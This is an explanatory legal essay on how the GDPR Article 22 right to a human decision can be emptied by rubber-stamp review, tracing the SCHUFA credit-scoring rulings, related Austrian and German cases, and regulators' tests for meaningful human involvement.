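# How a right to a human decision can be hollowed out by rubber-stamp compliance

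## What a right to a human decision promises

A right to a human decision entitles people to have a person, not a machine alone, make or remake a consequential decision about them. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. The article covers decisions such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant or stopping a benefit. An organisation can honour the right by having someone look into the case and decide it. If someone instead rubber-stamps the machine's output, approving it without assessing the case, the decision can look the same in the organisation's records.

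A loan refusal in Germany, described by the Court of Justice of the EU in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), shows the difficulty. A lender turned down a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that supplies credit scores. SCHUFA scores a person by grouping her with people who have comparable characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did. OQ asked to see her data and to have some entries that she said were incorrect erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the actual decisions.

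That was formally true, but the German court hearing the case found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. A bank employee who signs such a refusal is recording a result that the score has already settled. The bank could not have explained the result to OQ either, since lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

### The text of Article 22

Paragraph 1 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, reliability or performance at work. A ruling on a pension has legal effects. An automatic refusal of credit has a similarly significant effect. An online price high enough to shut someone out of a service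 may have one too, an example that Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, takes from the data protection authorities.

The word "right" is a little misleading. A minority of lawyers read paragraph 1 as a right to object, which has no effect until somebody uses it. Most read it as a ban, and in 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU agreed, calling it a "prohibition in principle", which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. This matters to the many people who never learn that a machine decided about them.

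Paragraph 2 lifts the ban if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, repeat a colleague's comparison of the article to Swiss cheese.

Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the outcome. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and is therefore responsible for the decision. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had automated decisions about its riders under the contract exception without these safeguards. Where a law authorises the decision, Article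 22 requires only "suitable measures" and does not list them. Lazcoz and de Hert criticised this omission, and a year later the Court of Justice of the EU held that such a law must provide at least the same three safeguards.

Under paragraph 4, controllers may use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, in these permitted decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. They need suitable safeguards in both cases.

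Other articles of the GDPR require a controller that makes solely automated decisions to tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Once a person plays a real part in the decision, it is no longer "solely" automated, so the ban, the safeguards and these special disclosure duties no longer apply, though the rest of the GDPR does. An organisation therefore has a good deal to gain from being able to point to a human in the process, whether or not that human does much.

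Article 22 may yet change. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop this change. The governments announced their common position on 21 October 2026 in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before it could negotiate with the Council.

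### A human before the decision, or a human on request

Article 22 contains two promises. Where no exception applies, the ban in paragraph 1 means the controller must involve a person before the decision takes effect. Where an exception applies, the machine may decide alone, the decision takes effect at once, and a person reviews it only if the individual asks. Lazcoz and de Hert illustrate the difference with two examples from a 2020 Commission policy paper. Only a human may reject an application for social security benefits, but a machine may reject a credit card application if a human can review the rejection afterwards. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example of review on request, a bank's website automatically refuses a loan, and the customer can phone the bank to have an employee reconsider.

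A human who acts before the decision protects all applicants, including those who would never have complained. But according to Lazcoz and de Hert, individuals have no right to know who the reviewer was or to have access to them, so an applicant has little way to find out whether anyone opened the file. Human intervention on request is easier to see, and it lets the applicant provide new information. The EU's data protection authorities tell the reviewer in their guidelines to consider anything the person adds, but do not give this instruction for a human who acts beforehand. However, intervention on request comes after the harm has begun, and only people who ask for it receive it.

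Lazcoz and de Hert argue that the core of paragraph 3 is the right to contest the decision. In their view, human intervention on request serves that right, because a person contesting a decision needs someone to contest it to. This reading is persuasive for paragraph 3, but it does not carry over to paragraph 1, where a human must be present even if nobody disputes the result.

### Where the right came from

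The idea predates the GDPR by four decades. A provision in France's 1978 data protection act was the model for Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which extended the rule to all member states. Hardly anyone used Article 15. Zuiderveen Borgesius calls it a dead letter, and Lazcoz and de Hert report the common view among scholars that authorities rarely enforced it, few people understood it and organisations could easily get around it.

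Weak sanctions explain some of this. In *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2019), Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius blame small fines for poor compliance with the Directive as a whole. Even in 2017, France's regulator could fine Facebook at most €150,000 for tracking users. They read the GDPR, which has far larger penalties, as showing a clear policy preference for keeping humans in decision-making.

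However, bigger fines do little when a rule is easy to get around, and the GDPR kept the word "solely". In 2022 Lazcoz and de Hert concluded that Article 22, like its predecessor, had become an unenforceable, second-class right. The OQ judgment a year later, usually called the SCHUFA ruling, makes that conclusion look too gloomy, because the judges treated the calculation of a credit score as a decision under Article 22.

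### What the right is for

Catching errors is the most practical purpose that lawmakers and scholars have claimed for the right. A machine may rely on a wrong record or apply a pattern that holds for a group but not for the individual, and a person who checks the case may notice. The GDPR's preamble says controllers should correct inaccuracies, keep the risk of error low and prevent discriminatory effects, and the Court of Justice of the EU drew on it when explaining what Article 22 protects people from. Whether reviewers do catch errors is an empirical question, and Lazcoz and de Hert doubt that a person can make up for a machine's flaws. They also quote the legal scholar Maja Brkan, who doubts that a reviewer can justify departing from an output that rests on complex relations across many other datasets.

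A separate aim is to let people be heard. When the Commission first proposed the Directive in 1990, it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that powerful institutions would base decisions on a person's "data shadow", the profile they had compiled, and that the person would lose any influence over the result. An employee who listens to a refused applicant but cannot change the refusal does not meet that concern, because the applicant still has no influence.

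In its revised proposal of 1992, the Commission also worried that human decision-makers may give too much weight to the results of sophisticated software, because they look objective and beyond dispute, and so abdicate responsibility. On this view, the right exists so that someone answers for the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert consider this the more important and more neglected purpose. They tie it to the GDPR's accountability principle, under which a controller must comply with the law and be able to demonstrate that it does. OQ's case, where SCHUFA pointed to its partners and the partners relied on SCHUFA, shows what goes wrong when no one answers for a decision. This purpose is also the easiest to fake, because a signature provides someone to blame even if that person decided nothing.

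The broadest claim for the right is that it protects dignity. On this view, people should have the main part in defining who they are, and a decision drawn purely from their data takes this away from them. This objection would stand even if the machine never made a mistake, which makes it hard to test or refute. Lawyers sometimes call Article 22 the Kafka provision, after the novel *The Trial*, in which an unreasoning authority arrests and condemns Joseph K. But the officials who torment him are all human, and their involvement does not protect his dignity.

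These purposes can conflict. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people who check it, accuracy is a reason to give reviewers less freedom to overrule it, but dignity is not. The legal scholar Aziz Huq goes further and argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better.

### Form and substance

A right to a human decision has substance when a reviewer can change the outcome and does so if the case warrants it. A nominal reviewer is formally responsible for a decision but has no influence on it in practice, so the outcome would be the same without them and the right exists only in form.

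The test is whether the reviewer would reach a different result in a case that called for one. Frequent agreement with the machine doesn't show this by itself, because both careful and careless reviewers will confirm every output if every output is right.

Disagreement with the machine does not prove much either. Suppose that a bank's system refuses 1,000 loan applications and that 50 of the refusals are wrong. One reviewer confirms all 1,000, so the outcomes are the same as they would be without a review. Another reverses 50 refusals, of which 40 were wrong and 10 were sound. A third also reverses 50 but picks them at random, and so will probably correct only two or three of the wrong ones. The second and third reviewers have the same override rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers change, at 5%. But the second has an error-catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers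 correct, of 80%, while the third has one of about 5%. The third reviewer changes outcomes, so the review is more than a formality, but it lacks substance because the changes are unrelated to the merits of the applications.

The law has moved some way towards requiring more than a token human role. The data protection authorities' guidelines require human involvement to be "meaningful", and a Dutch court adopted the same word in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Lazcoz and de Hert support the standard because the protection fails if minimal involvement is enough, but they admit that "meaningful" is hard to define.

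A right to a human decision can stay in force but lose its substance in five ways. Organisations and courts can read "solely automated" so narrowly that adding a token human exempts a decision from the rule. Reviewers can lack the authority, information or expertise to disagree with the machine. Capable reviewers can defer to it anyway. Their case loads can leave them too little time to examine each decision. Review can also be limited to people who ask for it.

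## How "solely automated" has been read, and what the SCHUFA ruling changed

### The threshold effect

Article 22 applies to a decision in full or not at all, so a single human step can remove both the safeguards and the special duties to inform. This is the threshold effect. Suppose two lenders buy the same credit scores and refuse everyone below the same cut-off. At one, software sends the refusals. At the other, an employee sees each score on a screen and clicks to confirm it. If that click means the decision is no longer solely automated, the second lender doesn't need a contract, statute or consent to justify deciding this way, and it doesn't have to offer a review on request or explain the logic of the score. Its applicants have fewer rights, although they are refused for the same reasons.

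According to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, an online commentary that concentrates on German practice, the right to human intervention has nothing left to apply to once a person has reviewed the output on its merits, because the review has already taken place. That is reasonable if the person did look at the case, but if the review was nominal, the applicant gets no real review before the decision and has no right to one afterwards. That applicant is legally worse off than one refused by the software alone.

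An organisation with a human in the process must still follow the general principles of data protection and record a lawful basis for using the data, according to *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. But the guidance only suggests that the organisation "may want to" tell people about automated decision-making that involves profiling. The ICO is now revising the guidance because Parliament changed the British rules in 2025.

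An organisation gets the same exemption whether a person reviews a case carefully or just clicks to approve it, and clicking takes much less work. How far organisations can exploit this depends on how courts read "solely" and "decision" in Article 22(1).

### The narrow reading

On a narrow reading, "solely" excludes any process with a human step in it, and "decision" means only the final act, such as a bank's refusal. A score is then just preparation for someone else's decision. This reading has some merit, because the legislators chose the word "solely" and a rule that depends on whether an employee signed is easy to apply. SCHUFA relied on the narrow sense of "decision". PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies* reports that SCHUFA maintained that it made no decision by calculating a score, and that, at most, its customer made an automated decision if it turned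 someone away solely because of the score.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), the country's highest civil court, took a very similar view in January 2014, under the German law that implemented the 1995 Directive. A woman's car loan had fallen through after SCHUFA supplied incorrect information about her, and she wanted to know how it had calculated her scores. The judges held that SCHUFA had to disclose the data it had used but could keep the weights and comparison groups secret. In their view, scoring led to an automated decision only if the body responsible for the decision relied exclusively on the score without further examination, and not if a person still had to reach a conclusion based on it.

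In principle, this formula would cover a decision that a bank employee only signs. But it made the applicant's rights depend on what happened inside the bank, which she could not see. Even if she could have proved that the bank relied only on the score, the decision would still have been the bank's, while SCHUFA had the information she wanted.

The narrow reading fits a process in which one person makes one decision at one moment. Many real processes have several stages, some manual and some automated. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identifies five complications in applying Article 22 to this kind of multi-stage profiling.

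One difficulty is selective automation. A lender's staff may read most applications with care while its software rejects the lowest-scoring tenth unseen. The process as a whole then has plenty of human involvement, but the people in that tenth get none of it. Another difficulty is identifying the decision. If an agency calculates a score, a broker uses it to choose which lenders to approach and a lender then makes an offer, any of these steps could count as the decision. It is also unclear whether an effect must actually occur to count as significant, or whether it is enough that it could. For example, a low score could shut someone out of the housing market, but it won't have that effect if they never look for a flat.

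The other two complications concern the early stages. Suppose software picks 20 of 500 job applicants, and a manager interviews all 20 and chooses one. The manager's choice is clearly a human decision, but the software has already rejected 480 people the manager never heard of. A lawyer who looks only at the manager's choice may never ask about those rejections. Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could derive clear and consistent rules for many realistic processes of this kind. A review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, highlighted their observation that many other jurisdictions have similar default bans, so the problem extends beyond the EU.

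### OQ's complaint and SCHUFA's defence

The Court of Justice of the EU first interpreted Article 22 in the case of OQ, whose refused loan was described earlier. Her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The score estimates how likely a person is to meet their payment commitments, and a layperson could easily mistake 85.96% for a good mark.

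OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020 because it saw no proof that SCHUFA had broken paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, the German provision on scoring. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court doubted that a company in SCHUFA's position could fall outside Article 22, and in October 2021 it referred the question to the Court of Justice.

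SCHUFA again argued that lenders made the decisions. It also tried to have the reference dismissed, partly because it said it had given OQ enough information and had already erased the disputed score. The Court of Justice replied that the national court decides whether it needs an answer, and then considered the substance of the case.

### The three conditions

The judges took the elements of Article 22(1) in turn: a decision, solely automated processing, and legal or similarly significant effects.

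The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice read the word broadly, noting that the preamble allows a decision to "include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It concluded that the concept can cover many acts that affect a person, including the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

The judges dealt with "solely automated" in one paragraph. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the calculation as automated. They considered only how the score came about, which involved no human. They did not ask whether the bank employee who handled OQ's application had played a real part.

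The Court of Justice considered the bank's conduct under the condition about effects. Because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse low scorers "in almost all cases", the Court of Justice concluded that the score affected the applicant at least significantly. Genicot thinks the judges curiously swapped two of the conditions, since whether the score settles the applicant's fate seems to bear more on whether it is a decision. The swap doesn't change the result, but it means the judges decided the case on how much the score influenced the bank and didn't address how much human involvement Article 22 requires.

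The court therefore held that an agency's automated calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

### The gap in protection

The Court of Justice supported this reading by considering the consequences of rejecting it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the logic of its scores, because it would not be making automated decisions. The bank might have that duty but could not fulfil it, because it generally lacks the information. The judges saw a risk that organisations would circumvent Article 22 when three parties were involved, leaving a "lacuna in legal protection".

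This is the most persuasive part of the judgment, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what a decision is. Two firms can divide a process so that neither has both the duty to explain and the means to do so, but the court's reading places the duty on the firm that has the means.

The ruling also put SCHUFA's business at risk. Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so if the scores were decisions, SCHUFA needed an exception even if nobody complained. The Wiesbaden court thought only paragraph 31 could provide one, but doubted that it did, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that if paragraph 31 was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of the prohibition.

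### Two lenders and one cut-off

The judges did not say what percentage of a lender's decisions must follow a score for the lender to be drawing "strongly" on it. For example, two lenders might each receive 100 applications from people who scored below the same cut-off, and Lender A might refuse 98 of them while Lender B refuses 60.

A's record matches the finding in OQ's case, so the scores that the agency sends to A are very probably decisions under Article 22. The scores it sends to B are harder to classify. B accepted 40 people despite their scores, so it evidently considers other things too. But a lender can draw strongly on a score without following it almost every time. Near-automatic refusal was enough in OQ's case, and the Court of Justice did not say it was required.

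Each lender's refusal rate for people above the cut-off would help show whether the score is decisive. If B also refuses 55 out of 100 of those people, a low score adds only five percentage points to the chance of a refusal and can hardly be decisive. If B refuses 5 out of 100, a low score makes refusal twelve times as likely, and the applicant has a good argument that it was decisive. A's figure needs the same check. Perhaps A's staff look at income first and would have refused nearly all of the 98 without seeing a score.

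An average can also hide two different procedures. Suppose B's software automatically refuses the 60 lowest scorers and passes the other 40 to an employee, who approves them all. This is the selective automation that Binns and Veale described. Overall, B seems to rely on scores only moderately, but the score alone decided those 60 applications. Since Article 22 protects individuals, a court should ask how B treats applicants in the claimant's position and give little weight to its overall rate.

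### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what a person can learn about a score once Article 22 applies. *Explaining Credit Scores*, by Langenbucher and Bauer, reports that a mobile phone company refused to extend an Austrian woman's contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had given her too low a score.

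The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that would let her understand which of her data the agency had used, and how. A complicated formula would not meet that standard, and the agency did not have to hand over its algorithm. One acceptable method is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That information shows someone who wants to contest a refusal which entries in the file are worth disputing.

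Trade secrecy had protected SCHUFA in 2014 and had kept the weights from OQ. The 2025 ruling narrowed that protection. According to heise online's report *ECJ*, the judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded business secrets from the right to information. A company that wants to keep something secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. SCHUFA welcomed the ruling and said it would make scoring easier to understand.

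OQ's own case had a similar outcome. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that on 19 November 2025 the Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had violated the right of access by failing to explain which factors had produced her score of 85.96% and how much weight each carried. The court required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA explain the score properly. The decision came seven years after her complaint.

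### The Austrian employment service

Austrian courts applied the SCHUFA reasoning beyond credit scoring. The public employment service, the AMS, had developed a statistical model that sorted jobseekers into groups by whether their estimated chances of finding work were high, medium or low. The groups guided what support people would receive. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020. That December the Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition, reasoning that a counsellor made the final decision about each jobseeker.

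This was the narrow reading again. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set aside the lower court's judgment. It held that a counsellor's formal power to decide was not enough if the calculated group in fact determined what the counsellor did, and that the lower court had to examine whether it did. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) has since restated the test in another case, holding that profiling is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides what a third party does and thereby significantly affects the person.

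Unlike OQ's case, the AMS case involved no outside agency. The AMS both ran the model and employed the counsellors, so the same body held the information and owed the duty. The Austrian judges still applied the SCHUFA test, treating it as a rule about reviewers in general, which the Court of Justice has not done.

### Proving that the score decided

Most of the later litigation in Germany was about evidence. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out that national courts had to establish case by case whether a score determined a bank's lending decision, because the Court of Justice had not presumed that scores generally do. A rejected applicant, however, has no access to the bank's files.

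German courts disagreed about how readily to find that a score had decisively influenced a decision. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth favoured applicants by adopting a rebuttable presumption that a company which pays for an agency's scores lets them decisively influence its decisions (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Several higher regional courts, including those in Munich, Hamm and Stuttgart, were stricter.

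The BGH settled the matter on 21 October 2026 in four parallel cases against SCHUFA, which now go back to the higher regional court in Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of these cases, in which a man asked SCHUFA for his data in 2023 and received a table of all the scores it had sent out about him in twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, the stated probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the difference. The Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the most influential criteria, and SCHUFA appealed.

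Twelve years after its earlier ruling, the BGH accepted that calculating a score is itself a decision, even before the agency sends it to anyone. But it overturned the Dresden judgment because the judges there had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man. According to the BGH, a person is significantly affected only if a third party relies decisively on the score when entering into, performing or ending a contract. SCHUFA says it calculates a "base score" purely for the person's own information and never passes it on. If so, that score is not covered.

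The BGH was much more favourable to applicants on the question of proof. They need to show only that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive, and the agency has to undermine that presumption. SCHUFA could not do so by pointing out that banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves. According to Pfitzer, the court reasoned that this duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice.

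The BGH did not treat a rule telling reviewers to think independently as evidence that they do. This matters well beyond credit, because organisations often cite such rules to defend a nominal reviewer.

Beata Hubrig's commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) praises the presumption, comparing it to inferring lightning from thunder. But Hubrig objects that people can demand a full explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat, so the right of access becomes a way to limit the damage afterwards. The criticism is fair, although the BGH was following the structure of Article 22, which does not cover a score without significant effects.

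### A German exception for scoring

Germany's legislature responded to the SCHUFA ruling by writing an exception. A first draft lapsed at the end of a parliamentary term. The government parties revived it in a bill on consumer credit, and the new paragraph 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act replaced paragraph 31 on 20 November 2026. In February 2026, Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom (2026), had welcomed the aim of legal certainty but argued that the draft failed to provide it, and objected in particular to an absolute ban on using address data.

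In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), issued six days after the provision took effect, the country's data protection authorities regard it as a further exception to the ban in Article 22(1), of the kind Article 22(2) lets national law create. It does not replace the legal basis that any use of personal data needs under the GDPR.

The Court of Justice had brought scoring under the ban, but paragraph 37a exempts qualifying scores. German applicants keep the safeguards that the SCHUFA ruling made compulsory for such laws, including human intervention on request, but a human does not check every low score before it does harm.

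Paragraph 37a contains lists that reflect how the legislature balanced the interests at stake in scoring. The Datenschutzkonferenz expects controllers to consider those lists when they justify scoring on the basis of legitimate interests, even if a human makes the final decision and Article 22 does not apply. A lender that adds a token reviewer would therefore escape fewer restrictions than before, though courts may not share the regulators' interpretation.

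### Changes in contracts and practice

Credit agencies reacted to the SCHUFA ruling partly by protecting themselves through contracts that oblige customers not to rely on a score solely or to a determining degree, according to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. The same commentary concludes that lenders must treat an outside score as one part of their own assessment. The consultancy PwC Legal advises financial firms that they also need to tell consumers how scores influence credit decisions.

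These clauses are not entirely new. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, wrote shortly after the judgment that agencies' contracts typically told lenders to consider other factors. The Wiesbaden court found that lenders refused almost everyone with a low score. If they did so despite such instructions, more clauses of the same sort are unlikely to change much. The clauses may still help an agency argue in court that a lender who follows a score blindly is breaking the contract, though the BGH's answer on the duties of banks would seem to apply here too.

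In spring 2026 SCHUFA also began to replace its six older scores for different industries with a single score based on twelve criteria. Blasek (2025) counts more than 250 criteria behind the older scores, some of them hard to explain. SCHUFA dates its push for transparency to 2022, before the Court of Justice's ruling, so the ruling may not have prompted the change. A simpler score makes the reviewer's job easier, since a bank employee who can see what went into it has some chance of noticing that it is wrong.

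The change affects almost every adult in Germany. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, on complaints about the new system, cites SCHUFA's own figure of around 68 million people in its files. Opening a current account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly triggers a credit check.

The Court of Justice appears not to have ruled on Article 22 again in 2026. It may soon have to, because Kellner and Legath (2025) report in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* that a court has referred new questions about automated credit checks.

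### Objections to the ruling

Critics mainly object that "draws strongly" is undefined. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, notes that the judgment leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how to show this in practice. Boardman and Lölfing go further and call the premise questionable, given what lenders must do under the contracts.

The standard is vague, but a fixed percentage would be worse. If the threshold were 90%, a lender could stay below it by approving a few low scorers at random, without giving any application more attention. Judges apply open standards all the time, and under the BGH's presumption both sides now know who has to prove what. As for the contracts, the Court of Justice had to work with the facts the Wiesbaden court found, and those facts concerned what banks did.

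Genicot points out that the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does, depending on conduct that the agency doesn't control. Yet the agency must inform people before it processes their data, a point Genicot takes from Binns and Veale, so it would have to know in advance how its customers will use the score. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, which would be simpler to apply and would also meet Hubrig's complaint about timing. US law offers a model, because it requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever anyone later does with the score. The BGH, by contrast, requires an actual effect, so in Germany the status of a score still depends on what the agency's customer does with it.

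Another objection is that the ruling burdens a company that doesn't decide anything, because SCHUFA grants no loans and has no contract with the people it scores. Hoffmann answers that the judgment prevents gaps in protection where three parties are involved. This is convincing for explanations, because only the agency can explain the score.

It is less convincing for human intervention. A SCHUFA employee who reviews a complaint can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but only the bank can grant the loan, and its employee may not know why the score is low. An applicant could need both employees. The Court of Justice left open whether the bank's refusal is a second automated decision with its own safeguards, and assumed so only for the sake of argument.

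### The reviewer inside the firm

Because no one at SCHUFA had any part in OQ's score, the Court of Justice did not have to decide how much a person must do before a decision is no longer solely automated. An agency could try to exploit this gap by having employees look over scores before sending them out. The judges' concern about circumvention suggests that a glance would not be enough, but a company with files on 68 million people could hardly review every score properly.

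If the lender's staff really assess each application, the score is no longer decisive, and the credit agency's calculation no longer counts as a decision under Article 22. The agency's legal duties therefore depend on how carefully another company's employees work, which the agency can't observe and has limited means to influence.

Many lenders also calculate scores in-house, so they have all the information and the argument about a gap between companies no longer applies. Boardman and Lölfing think courts may be able to treat such cases differently. If they do, a bank could avoid the SCHUFA ruling by building its own model and having its own staff confirm the results. The Austrian judgment on the AMS weighs against this distinction. So does the purpose of Article 22, since an applicant is no better off when the model and the nominal reviewer belong to the same firm.

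The narrow reading survives in recruitment. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* still treats the automated pre-selection of job applicants as preparation for a later human decision, and as generally outside the ban. This is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA ruling, because no human decision follows for the 480 applicants the manager never sees.

The commentary proposes that a reviewer who does see the file must have discretion and actually use it. This resembles the "meaningful" involvement that the data protection authorities' guidelines require and that a Dutch court looked for in the Uber and Ola cases. On any of these readings, Article 22 does not apply if the reviewer has the authority and information to reject a score and examines the application before accepting it. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether it applies when a reviewer has the authority but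 never uses it.

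## Reviewers who lack authority, information or expertise

Because the Court of Justice has not settled how much human involvement is enough, data protection authorities and national courts have had to work it out. They look mainly at whether the reviewer could have changed the result and knew enough to tell when it was wrong. An organisation may be able to name a reviewer who had neither the power nor the knowledge to correct a wrong result.

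### What regulators expect of a reviewer

Most regulators start from WP251, the February 2018 guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities require human involvement to be "meaningful". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's authority, the AEPD, quotes the central passage, under which a controller cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. WP251 also requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. Controllers should record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks of a planned use of data.

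In WP251's example of sufficient human review, a person reviews what is in effect a system's recommendation and considers other factors before making the final decision. Many quick approvals don't meet this standard, because a reviewer who sees only the recommendation has no other factors to consider.

The AEPD recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Authority means the organisation has given the reviewer the power to change the outcome. Competence is the training to evaluate the decision and the system behind it. Capacity covers practical means, such as information, suitable software and enough time. A diligent reviewer uses these powers, and an independent one can do so without pressure from inside or outside the organisation.

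The UK regulator, the ICO, uses a shorter test in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report on recruitment. A person must really be able to affect the outcome before it takes effect, which requires "authority, discretion and competence". Someone who applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate does not count as meaningfully involved. British law now uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement", and the ICO began consulting on detailed guidance about the new wording on 31 March 2026.

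The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has gone into the most practical detail. In March 2025 it published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), with dozens of questions for organisations to ask themselves, such as whether reviewers can correct the data and whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. The final version, which the authority announced that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), covers the same four areas as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance.

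None of these documents binds a court, and their labels differ slightly, but they all rest on the idea that a reviewer needs several things at once. An experienced caseworker who can't change the result is as ineffective as a senior manager who can change it but can't interpret the score.

### Reviewers who cannot change the result

The AEPD illustrates missing authority with a prisoner's application for parole. The file includes an algorithm's prediction of whether the prisoner will reoffend. A prison officer only carries out the judge's decision and cannot change it or the prediction. Although the officer takes part in the process, only the judge's involvement is relevant to whether a person made the decision.

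Other reviewers have formal authority but no means of using it. In an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager is competent and informed enough to see immediately that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never received instructions for making changes in the system, so the false record remains.

Software can also limit a reviewer's authority by offering too few options. The Dutch authority points out that an official who could once have tailored a solution may now only be able to choose yes or no. A loan officer with two buttons can't offer a smaller loan or wait for a missing payslip. Timing can have the same effect. The AEPD mentions decisions about boarding a flight or attending an event, where the consequences may follow too quickly for anyone to step in.

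Pressure on reviewers is harder to see from outside. According to the AEPD, an organisation may limit how many results its staff can dispute, or create adverse consequences for those who dispute them. Heavy investment in a system can also discourage people from questioning it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes an intermediary that assesses insurance claims and instructs both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Those assessors may be free to overrule the algorithm only to the policyholder's disadvantage.

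The Dutch authority also warns that reviewers will hesitate to overrule a system if they are held responsible for their mistakes. Overruling the system is usually riskier for the official than confirming its output. An official who clears a flagged claimant who turns out to be a fraudster has made a visible error against the system's advice, whereas the harm from confirming a false flag falls on a claimant who may never find out how the mistake happened. An unsure official therefore has a good reason to confirm the flag, even without particularly trusting the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records the ICO's view that reviewers must be confident that they will not be penalised for overriding an output.

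### Reviewers who do not know why the machine flagged a case

A reviewer with full authority to overrule a decision still needs a reason to do so. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to score benefit applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for a manual check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

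One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials who didn't know that nationality had raised a family's score could not allow for its effect. They might even have taken the score as a sign that someone had already found something wrong. A small discrepancy in an application or in the records of childcare costs could lead the authority to reclaim the entire benefit. Better explanations alone would not have prevented the harm, which had other causes, including this all-or-nothing approach to repayment. But the manual check was supposed to protect families from the model's mistakes, and officials could not do that without knowing what had raised a family's score.

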